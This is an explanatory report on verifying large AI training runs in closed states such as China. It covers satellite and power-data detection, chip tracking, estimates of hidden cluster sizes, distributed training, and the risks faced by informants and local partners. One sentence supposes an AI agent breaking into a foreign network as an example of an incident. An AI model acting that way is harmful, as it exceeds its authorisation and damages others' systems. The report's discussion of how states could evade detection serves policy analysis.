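# Verifying AI Training in Closed States and the Risks to Those Who Do It

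## What has to be verified and who does the verifying

Verifying AI training means finding out whether someone is training a large AI model, and whether that training breaks a commitment, without relying on the developer's word. Many of the methods come from arms control, where inspectors and satellite analysts have checked commitments on nuclear and chemical weapons for decades. Verification is difficult in closed states, where outsiders cannot freely visit sites, read official records or question people about AI development.

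Suppose an outside body, such as a foreign government, an international agency or a research group, suspects a large training run (the computation that produces an AI model) in a state that won't allow it to inspect. What can it find out, and whom does it put at risk by trying? Researchers have written a good deal about what outsiders could detect, but very little about how the work harms the people who do it. Much of the evidence on that harm therefore comes from other fields, such as nuclear inspection, labour auditing and human rights work, and the comparison is closer on some points than on others.

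### Four claims that need different evidence

A suspicion of prohibited AI training involves four claims: that a data center exists, that it holds AI chips, that the chips are training a model, and that the training breaks a rule. Each can be true while the next is false, and evidence that proves one may be nearly useless for proving another.

An analyst can often establish from satellite images that a site has a large building with heavy cooling. But to find out what is in the racks, she needs shipping or purchase records, or someone who has been inside and counted.

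The presence of chips also does not prove that training is taking place. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language digest of a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, points out that most chips that run AI can also train it. An owner can claim that the whole cluster only answers customers' queries (inference), and a chip count cannot disprove this. For better evidence, MIRI suggests logs of what the chips did, a re-run of some of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and measurements of power draw and network traffic that distinguish one kind of work from another. Such measurements are much more useful once the verifier has had temporary access to sample workloads from the site, but a closed state refuses that sort of access.

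*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses possible agreements that would cap total computation, require a licence, or restrict the training data or algorithms. To establish a violation, an investigator who has proved that a model is being trained would still have to show how large the run was or what went into it.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a violation exists than if none does. To take invented figures, suppose an analyst believes that one in ten large new data centers in a region is running forbidden training, which gives starting odds of 1 to 9. She learns that one of them draws power steadily day and night. She would expect that at nine in ten forbidden sites and six in ten innocent ones, so the ratio is 1.5, and her estimate rises from 10% to about 14%. Suppose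 instead that an engineer at the site passes her what look like internal job logs, and she judges them fifty times more probable if the violation is real. Her estimate then rises from 10% to about 85%. Real figures would differ, but inside evidence would probably still be much more informative than power data. Evidence that distinguishes training from other work tends to come from inside the building, and so from someone within the state's reach.

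States can observe one another without consent through national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Inspections, interviews and audits require the consent of the state being examined. Wasil and colleagues add methods that depend on the hardware and need manufacturers' cooperation, such as chips that report their own location. In one version that MIRI describes, a chip exchanges signals with several servers, and the delays give its rough position. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's private key and fake its responses.

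Wasil and colleagues classify whistleblowers as national technical means, alongside satellites, because leaking doesn't require a government's permission. They also include energy monitoring, one version of which uses grid data from espionage, meaning that someone copies a utility's files or breaks into its network. This grouping is useful to a planner who wants to know which methods work without a treaty. But it makes a person who may go to prison look like an instrument, so the narrower sense of the term is more useful for asking who gets hurt.

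The verifier's job also depends on whether a cluster, a group of AI chips that work together, has been declared. An owner declares a cluster by reporting it to those entitled to know of it. The verifier then knows where to look and has to check what the chips do. If the cluster is undeclared, she must first find it, and it could be in any data center in the country or in some buildings that do not look like data centers.

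### What a run of 10^26 FLOP requires

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, a figure that is now dated. The example here is a run ten times larger, on Nvidia's H100 data-center chips. Analysts commonly convert other hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

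An H100 can in principle do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand chips would then do 4 x 10^18 operations a second and take 2.5 x 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26. For electricity, the estimate assumes 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the server, network and cooling.

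| H100 chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Power | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years | 1–1.5 MW | 70–105 GWh |
| 10,000 | about 290 days | 10–15 MW | 70–105 GWh |
| 100,000 | about 29 days | 100–150 MW | 70–105 GWh |

The energy is the same in every row because the amount of computation is the same. A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, but rivals will have overtaken a model that takes eight years to train, so a fast run needs tens of thousands of chips. These have to be obtained, paid for, housed and connected to the grid, and the cooling system must remove nearly all the electricity they use as heat. Contractors, customs officers and grid engineers will each know about some part of this work.

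Running the calculation in reverse shows the limits of such traces. An outsider who learns that a site draws 100 megawatts can infer, on the same assumptions, that it could hold some 67,000 to 100,000 H100s and do between 0.7 and 1 x 10^26 FLOP in a month. But the power reading would be the same if the site served a chatbot to the public, trained a dozen small models, or ran ordinary cloud computing with few AI chips. Newer chips would also do more work for the same power. Wasil and colleagues concede that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations.

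An evader can also alter the traces, for example by putting data centers underground or inside power plants, pumping waste heat into a large body of water, or using shell companies and older or home-made chips. Splitting the run across ten sites with 1,000 chips each would reduce the power draw to 1 to 1.5 megawatts per site. The run would still take 290 days if the links between sites did not slow it, but they probably would, because chips exchange data at high bandwidth during training. Even so, MIRI notes that monitoring only large data centers gives evaders a reason to split training across smaller ones.

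The chips may be outside the closed state. Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power in data centers abroad, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the practice, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An analyst who searches only Chinese territory would miss a training run abroad, however good her images were.

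That would be a false negative, a real cluster that a method misses. Modelling is needed to work out how small a cluster must be to escape notice. The opposite error, a false positive, is a harmless building or record that the method flags, and China has many candidates. Beijing launched a national project in 2022 to process data from the developed east in the rural west, where renewable energy is plentiful and temperatures are lower. ICDS's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), from an Estonian defence think tank, credits the project with a real increase in national computing capacity. This policy would produce large new buildings with high power use in western China even if there were no secret programme.

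### The people who gather the evidence

An intermediary is a person or organisation that gathers or passes on the evidence but is neither the state under scrutiny nor the government that wants the answer. Satellite analysts, the most familiar kind, buy commercial images and work from a desk, usually in another country. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used such images to reveal maintenance, new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. The example is only partly comparable to AI, because the analysts already knew what Lop Nur was for.

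Supply-chain investigators follow chips through customs filings, company registers, tenders and resellers. They can show that hardware entered a country and sometimes who bought it, but seldom how it is now used. Auditors are invited by a company or its customers and mostly see what the host chooses to show them.

States grant inspectors a right of entry, usually by treaty. Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, use satellite images to test what a state has told them and to plan their visits. That works because nuclear states have made declarations to compare the images with. No international body holds such declarations for AI data centers. Government officials can also make checks. Under the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, for example, they check what happens to exported defence goods, but in that case the government that wants the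 answer does the checking without an intermediary.

Journalists work from all of these sources and from people who talk to them. Some organisations exist mainly to take leaked material from insiders, try to authenticate it and decide what to pass on. Both need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where a document has been and who held it, because without one the accused state can call the document a forgery. But this record also identifies the person who leaked the document.

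Many of these organisations rely on local partners, who may be employees, contractors, interpreters, sources or allied groups living under the state's jurisdiction. A satellite analyst can work without them until the task is to find out what a building is for. Then someone may have to drive past the gate, read the tender notice or ring the subcontractor. The analyst abroad risks a hacked laptop or an entry ban, while the local partner has a job and relatives in the country and may be breaking a law that treats collecting such facts as espionage.

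Wasil and colleagues recognize that a determined state might block employees from contacting a verifier, and they suggest regular face-to-face interviews with staff to address this. Interviewing many employees routinely might also make it harder to tell which of them talked. But the state has to allow the interviews, and the states where informants most need them are the least likely to do so.

### How closed is a closed state?

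States are closed to different degrees, and a state can be more open about some things than others. China announces its data-center programmes, and its AI companies publish papers and release models for anyone to download. But outsiders cannot walk into a Chinese data center and look at the job logs, and an engineer who describes them to a foreigner takes a serious risk. Outsiders can therefore establish fairly easily that a data center exists in China, but they have difficulty establishing what its chips are used for.

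Russia let American inspectors onto its missile bases under the New START treaty until visits stopped in 2020, and it suspended its participation in 2023. Iran admitted IAEA inspectors to declared nuclear sites for years while it disputed what they could see elsewhere. Both have therefore consented to some inspections, but of warheads and uranium, which are far easier to define than a forbidden computation. Neither can readily buy advanced American chips legally, so diverted shipments are a natural place to start looking.

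The position in the Gulf is nearly the reverse. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have sought American chips under export licenses and build data centers with American companies, so suppliers and licensing officials can learn a good deal that journalists and independent auditors cannot. Much of the workforce is foreign and holds residence permits tied to a job, so an employee who talks can lose both the job and the permit.

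A secret programme in a democracy belongs on the same scale. Staff with security clearances face prosecution if they describe their work, and the site may not appear on any public register. Courts, legislators and a free press give outsiders more ways to learn about the programme, though often late. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's collection of phone records by giving documents to journalists, and he has lived in Russia since then.

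### Diplomacy as of December 2026

No binding agreement between the United States and China limits AI training, and neither government has announced anything that suggests one is near. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it but sets no limit on training.

China's commerce ministry said that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their economic and trade consultations, the state-run Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

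The planned US-China AI incident channel would tell each government only what the other chose to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Such notifications could be valuable after an accident, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, but they would not let anyone check for an undisclosed training run.

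Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

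*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centers with a mutually verified facility for confidential computations. The paper is fairly hopeful even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, but it finds much worse prospects for verifying detailed rules on mobile AI devices in weapons. The two presidents have thus reached an understanding close to the area where verification looks hardest, and have announced no limits on AI development in data centers, where it looks feasible. The hopeful finding also assumes that states let the monitoring hardware in. If they refuse, outsiders have to rely on satellites, records and people.

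聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News group, reported that the two sides had confirmed the exchange due by November for the 27th. That date was set in advance, so it does not establish that the session took place or produced anything. Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange might build some trust between the two sides' technical staff, though it would concern models that each country already admits to having. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

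Without a treaty, the rules that a hidden cluster in China would most plausibly break are American export controls. In November, Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reported. A more advanced Nvidia chip in a Chinese rack would therefore suggest a breach, whatever it was computing. An investigator could build that case from shipping records and serial numbers without learning whether the chip had trained a model.

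## Models of how large a hidden computing cluster could be

Several groups have tried to estimate from public data how large a cluster a state could hide. They combine chip production figures and engineering data on power and cooling with a good deal of judgment about how well a determined government can conceal a building. Their estimates range from about 10,000 chips to more than a million, mostly because the groups ask different questions. Some ask how big a building has to be before outsiders notice it, and others ask how many chips could go missing from the world's supply.

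### Three tasks for a verifier

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under someone's control. It divides the verifier's job into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips.

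They expect monitored chips to be manageable. Governments would gather the chips in known facilities, where inspectors have continuing physical access, cameras record activity, sensors measure power and network traffic, and verifiers re-run some of the declared work. If doubts remain, the inspectors can have the power cut and check that it stays off. A stricter limit on training makes monitoring more expensive because more owners come under the rules, but monitoring remains workable because inspectors check each chip individually.

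New chips also seem manageable to them because few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that the task of finding hidden chips will fail before the others do, because a smaller cluster gives off weaker signals and resembles a larger number of ordinary buildings. They also sorted the policies in eight published proposals by task and found that the proposals concentrate on monitored chips and give less attention to the other two tasks.

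This scheme assumes a state that has joined an agreement. If a closed state has not joined, there are no inspectors in its data centers, and outsiders can track only the chips that pass through countries willing to help. Alexander (2026) notes in *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a proposed deal between Washington and Beijing, that China has its own chip designers, such as Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC. Outsiders would also have to keep searching, because new chips can keep arriving at places they have already checked. If every new chip went to a monitored site, verifiers would need to look for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

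Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, though they acknowledge that these may stop a verifier before any technical limit does. That outcome is more likely in a closed state. Their estimates therefore describe roughly the best a verifier could do without obstruction.

### The size at which a cluster stops standing out

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove its roughly 10 megawatts of heat, but its computing equipment fits in about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual at buildings that small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American building statistics in which 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An analyst who sees a row of towers beside a small building therefore has good reason to investigate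 further.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

Electricity records also become less useful as clusters get smaller. A 2023 estimate that the paper cites put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough to examine one by one. It put the number above 0.1 megawatts, the load of about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other businesses draw a similar amount of power.

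Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this that outsiders could find most clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is trying to hide them. The chances of detection drop sharply below that size. The threshold rests on a single open study, which tested software for recognising data centers in satellite images. They concede that one study can show that detection is possible at this size but cannot establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller clusters.

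Another difficulty in applying the threshold to a closed state is that the building statistics are American, and cooling towers may be more or less common on small buildings elsewhere. A forbidden cluster may also be inside a known data center that the analyst has no particular reason to suspect.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that if the state conceals the cluster, outsiders cannot rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be hard. This range is their judgment rather than a calculation, and they say the uncertainty is large. The range matters because a fast run of 10^26 FLOP needs a cluster of this size.

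The earlier assumptions about chip speed also indicate which training limits a verifier might be able to enforce. Each H100 does about 10^22 FLOP in 290 days, so dividing a limit in FLOP by 10^22 gives the approximate number of chips needed to reach it in that time.

| Limit on one training run | H100s that reach it in 290 days | What the site would look like, from Koopmanschap and Barten's figures |
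|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | a building with chillers like a hospital's |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | a small building with unusually heavy cooling |
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | a site drawing about 100 MW |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set a strict limit on training: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A state could break the 10^24 limit in under ten months with a container of chips that no satellite would pick out. The 10^27 limits are much easier for outsiders to check, but they also permit much more powerful models.

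### How many chips could go missing

A verifier can avoid some of these problems by counting chips instead of looking for buildings. A developer can disguise a building or spread its contents across several, but the training run still needs roughly the same number of chips. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, and they come from a few factories.

Koopmanschap and Barten use this approach to get a rough upper bound. They start from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and estimate that investigators could trace all but about a million to an owner. The largest hidden cluster could then hold about a million chips.

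That bound is weaker than it looks because it assumes that every chip with a known owner is where it should be. An investigator may know which company bought a chip without knowing which building it is in. A government that wanted a secret cluster could order a well-known company to supply one from its own stock, and none of those chips would be among the million unaccounted for. On the other hand, those million chips probably belong to many owners around the world, so no single state could easily collect them.

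*AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the most explicit estimate of how much computing power one state could divert. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the chip supply and slow AI development. The project describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

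The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal begins and that the United States carries out its side competently. "Unambiguous" is a high bar, since American officials might have strong suspicions long before they had proof.

Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text and so is not an outside reviewer, attributes this confidence partly to the difficulty of hiding most chips, which are in giant data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. He estimates that they could locate 98.5% of chips, leaving 1.5% hidden, which is close to the top of the project's interval.

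Alexander also says that the United States could be confident of knowing where at least 98.5% of China's chips are. This claim is much stronger than the project's interval supports, because the interval is a share of the world's computing power, not China's. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, China has about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million chips, or about 5.5%. If that share held, 1.4% of the world's total would be about a quarter of China's. China's true share is uncertain, since smuggling and domestic production both add to it, but the hidden part of its stock could still be far larger than 1.5%.

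The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so in absolute terms the interval would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The project's central estimate is about 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of detection, and the covert project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000. At the rate assumed earlier, 500,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

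Existing smuggling gives some idea of whether such quantities are realistic. *Chip smuggling*, by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of 20.2 million chips, or more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The two figures are not directly comparable, because smugglers worked for years without a joint inspection regime to stop them, they left enough evidence for journalists and prosecutors to allege many of the cases, and nothing suggests that the chips ended up in one secret cluster. But the comparison shows that the low estimate depends heavily on the United States enforcing the rules far better than it has so far.

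The AI Futures Project considers a hidden cluster of this size tolerable because it treats the danger as a race, in which a secret programme with 500,000 chips falls behind open programmes with many millions. Alexander reports the project's calculation that the hidden share would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the danger as a threshold, so any hidden cluster able to cross it is a failure, however much computing power everyone else has. A cluster of 100,000 chips that would be a nuisance on the race view may therefore be a catastrophe on the threshold view. The race view becomes less reassuring if an agreement shuts down most of the world's AI chips, because the hidden cluster then has fewer rivals.

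Critics in the forum discussion of *AI 2040* focused on this point. One commenter argued that the plan would fail if researchers found and published a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, since a small secret programme could then use it. Another thought this unlikely because he estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power. A third noted that the plan lets computing power grow while holding algorithms back, so an unexpected breakthrough would have an unusually large effect. These comments concern what a hidden cluster could do and don't dispute the estimate of its size. The project team reports that its members had different intuitions about the size and that further work could improve the analysis considerably.

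### What silence from several methods proves

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They describe the layers as largely independent, and say that any one of them, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself.

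Baker and colleagues say the technical layers need much more research before they could reliably prevent cheating, while the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. They rank satellite images and open-source information lower, as supplements. Koopmanschap and Barten give satellites a larger role because they are concerned with undeclared sites, where sensors cannot be installed.

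Only two of the six layers, whistleblowers and intelligence work, remain in a closed state outside any agreement. Baker and colleagues list the effectiveness of both as unclear. The value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are. An intelligence agency's claims are hard for outsiders to check.

An invented example shows how much several methods can achieve together. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden cluster. If the cluster exists, satellite images would reveal it with probability 0.7, purchase records with probability 0.6, and insiders with probability 0.3. She uses all three methods and finds no sign of a cluster.

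If the methods are independent, the chance that all three would miss a real cluster is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.084. Assume that they never raise a false alarm, so that silence is certain if no cluster exists. The probability of a hidden cluster is then

(0.1 × 0.084) / (0.1 × 0.084 + 0.9) ≈ 0.9%.

Three mediocre methods have cut the analyst's estimate by a factor of about eleven, and even the weakest made a contribution.

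If there is an even chance that the concealer has found a way to defeat all three methods at once, the chance that they detect nothing despite a real cluster becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.084, or 0.542, and the analyst's estimate falls only to about 5.7%. Even a hundred such methods would not bring it below about 5.3% if the concealer still had an even chance of defeating them all. She would gain much more by reducing the chance of a common failure. If that chance were one in ten instead of one in two, the original three methods would bring her estimate down to about 1.9%.

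A single plan could defeat several detection methods at once. A government could put the chips in an existing data center that belongs to a large cloud company, where the building, the electricity bill and the chip purchases all have an innocent explanation. If the security service also vetted the staff, insiders would be less likely to talk. The best method to add is therefore one that such a plan would not defeat, even if it seldom detects anything.

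Real searches are also messier than the example. In a country with hundreds of large data centers, some method will nearly always flag something, and the analyst will spend her time on ambiguous leads instead of working out what it means to find nothing. Someone also has to decide whether a remaining 1% or 5% chance of a hidden cluster is small enough. Harack and colleagues discuss the certainty a verifier needs as one of the political choices in designing a regime. A government that regards one hidden cluster as an existential threat would want a much lower chance than one that fears losing a few months in a race.

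### Split training runs and falling compute needs

The size thresholds assume that the chips are in one place. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method makes it easier to spread them across several sites. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, and the groups combine their results only occasionally, so they exchange less data and can use slower links between sites.

*Import AI 398*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder (Clark, 2025), describes a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, that cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with similar quality. DeepMind's researchers tested it on models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Clark also mentions INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained on distributed hardware using an open version of the original method.

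These experiments were small. The largest DeepMind test took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, some 50,000 times less than the example run of 10^26. This estimate uses the usual rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and the tests followed a common recipe of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They show that the method works, but not that a state could train a leading model across dozens of secret sites. They also date from early 2025, so developers have had almost two years to improve the technique.

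Splitting a training run across several sites helps a state hide it only if each small site is much harder to find than one large site, because every additional site is another chance to be caught. Suppose outsiders would have a 70% chance of finding one large site. If the state divides the chips among ten sites and each has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that outsiders find at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If each site had an 11% chance of discovery, the total would be about 70% again, and splitting would not have reduced the risk.

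Splitting a training run across small sites may well make it harder to detect in satellite images, since a cluster of 1,000 chips has no distinctive cooling. It is less likely to hide the run from human sources, because ten sites need ten sets of guards, electricians and technicians, and probably more people in total who could talk. Outsiders who find one site may then trace the others through a shared supplier or network connection. A split run also needs just as many chips, so splitting does little to defeat an investigator who counts them.

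Falling compute needs are harder to counter, because they reduce the number of chips required as well. A report from RAND, an American research institute, notes that the computation language models need to reach a fixed level of performance halved repeatedly from 2012 to 2023. A model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 after a little over three more halvings, and about 100 after nearly seven. Better chips shrink the cluster faster, because the same computation fits in a smaller building and draws less power.

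In the table of training limits, each tenfold reduction moves a dangerous model up one row. An agreement would have to lower its limit to keep up, and verifiers would soon be looking for hospital-style chillers and then for shipping containers. Chip tracking would remain useful for longer, since Koopmanschap and Barten see no specific size at which it stops working, but stealing 100 chips in transit is much easier than stealing 10,000. Low-bandwidth training could also let developers use consumer graphics cards, which their analysis leaves out. Alexander expects that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, two states that do not trust each other will no longer be able to make a deal that both can check.

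Insiders would still know what the chips were doing, but fewer people work at a smaller cluster. If only a dozen people have ever seen the job logs, an outside organisation is less likely to hear from any of them, and the security service has only those dozen to question after a leak.

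## Tests of satellite images, heat and electricity data

The claim by Koopmanschap and Barten that outsiders could find most unhidden clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents depends mainly on satellite images. Few people have publicly tested such images, and most tests concern sites in the United States or the Gulf that their owners had already announced. An analyst who knows where a data center is can usually date its construction and estimate its power to within a factor of two. She has much less evidence if she doesn't know where to look, or if she wants to know what the chips are doing.

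### From a photograph to a power estimate

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers catalogue large AI data centers. They usually start by reading company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases until they can narrow the location to a county or town, and then look through images of that area. For example, they learned from a New York Times report that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. In Madison County they found a large patch of freshly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

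Warehouses and factories can be as big as data centers, so the analyst looks for three kinds of equipment together. Cooling units stand around the building or on its roof and look like rectangles with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the side. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. American substations are open yards full of boxes and cables, but Chinese ones are often inside a building, so the analyst may see only the cables coming out.

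She then uses free, frequent images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to work out when construction happened. Each pixel is ten metres across, which is too coarse to show a fan but fine enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Construction dates matter because owners bring data centers into use in stages, and because the dates help her guess which generation of chips is inside.

For the power estimate she needs commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. She identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans. Epoch has fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and these give the capacity of a unit from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then

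IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch calculates the whole site's peak power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for most others.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives the towers a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building states how much water the towers can circulate, and converting that flow into heat gives almost the same figure.

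Analysts can also check the result against permits. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit shows how many there are and how much power each supplies. Owners often install enough generators to carry the full load, so the generators' total capacity is a second estimate of the site's power, though Epoch warns that this is becoming less true of the largest sites. At Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources for the power of each building. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

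Most of these checks are unavailable in a closed state. The permits may not be online and the company may have said nothing, so the analyst is left with only the cooling model and perhaps a view of the substation.

### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be as much as twice Epoch's estimate or as little as half, because operators can run the same equipment at different settings. The errors that Epoch has found so far are smaller. In the two cases where it obtained the true capacity, the model's estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

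These figures probably make the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch tuned it on the same reference data after finding larger errors. A fairer test would use sites that were not used to build the model, preferably in a country with different equipment suppliers and construction practices.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which need a different calculation. Epoch caught the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error that only doubled the estimate might have gone unnoticed.

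Visible cooling does not currently reveal every cluster of 10,000 chips or more. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips without obvious fans outside, and Epoch's cooling model does not cover them. Epoch expects this design to become less viable as chips use more power in less space.

Epoch estimated that by 6 November 2026 it had catalogued sites with 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. A year earlier the share was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. This is fast progress for a nonprofit working largely from public sources, but most of it has been in the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an online guide that uses Epoch's data, says that only three of the 86 sites then in the data were Chinese. It attributes the low number to the limits of what open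 sources can verify, and warns that the number does not show where companies are building.

### What images reveal about the chips

Epoch also cannot see the chips directly, so it infers their type from who owns the data center and what that company was buying about three months before it opened. For instance, it assumes that a Google data center that opened in early 2026 holds the sixth and seventh generations of Google's own chips. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to estimate the number of chips.

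The chip type makes a large difference, as some of Epoch AI's latest estimates show. The last column divides each site's computing power by its IT power. The Omaha figures come from a separate Epoch AI site record.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | about 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 |
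| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 |
| Omaha, Nebraska (Google) | 237 MW | 199,000 | about 840 |

Abilene gets over 50% more computing power per megawatt than New Carlisle. Epoch projects that Omaha will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. An analyst with a perfect power estimate could therefore be wrong about computing power by a factor of two or three if she misjudged the chips. At a secret site she would not know who the owner was or what it had bought, so converting power to computing power is the step most likely to fail.

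In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing resources behind AI, similarly argued that analysts can hardly determine the number of chips, their type or a site's power consumption from satellite images, which limits the images' use for tracking the spread of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* replies that images are still valuable for checking visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for roughly estimating capacity. It adds that photographs taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the builders planned.

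The reply is convincing about buildings, but it concedes most of what matters to someone enforcing a limit on training. It accepts that no ordinary satellite image can show a chip. Epoch's results weaken the objection about power, at least where the cooling is visible and correctly identified, but they don't help determine how a site is used. Even after a thorough analysis, Epoch sometimes cannot tell which company is using a site, and its record for Omaha, which Google openly owns, marks the user as speculative.

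### Two sites compared with what companies had said

The federation's study supports its reply with two cases. The study's author, a trained imagery analyst, had worked on Epoch's project, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch's method.

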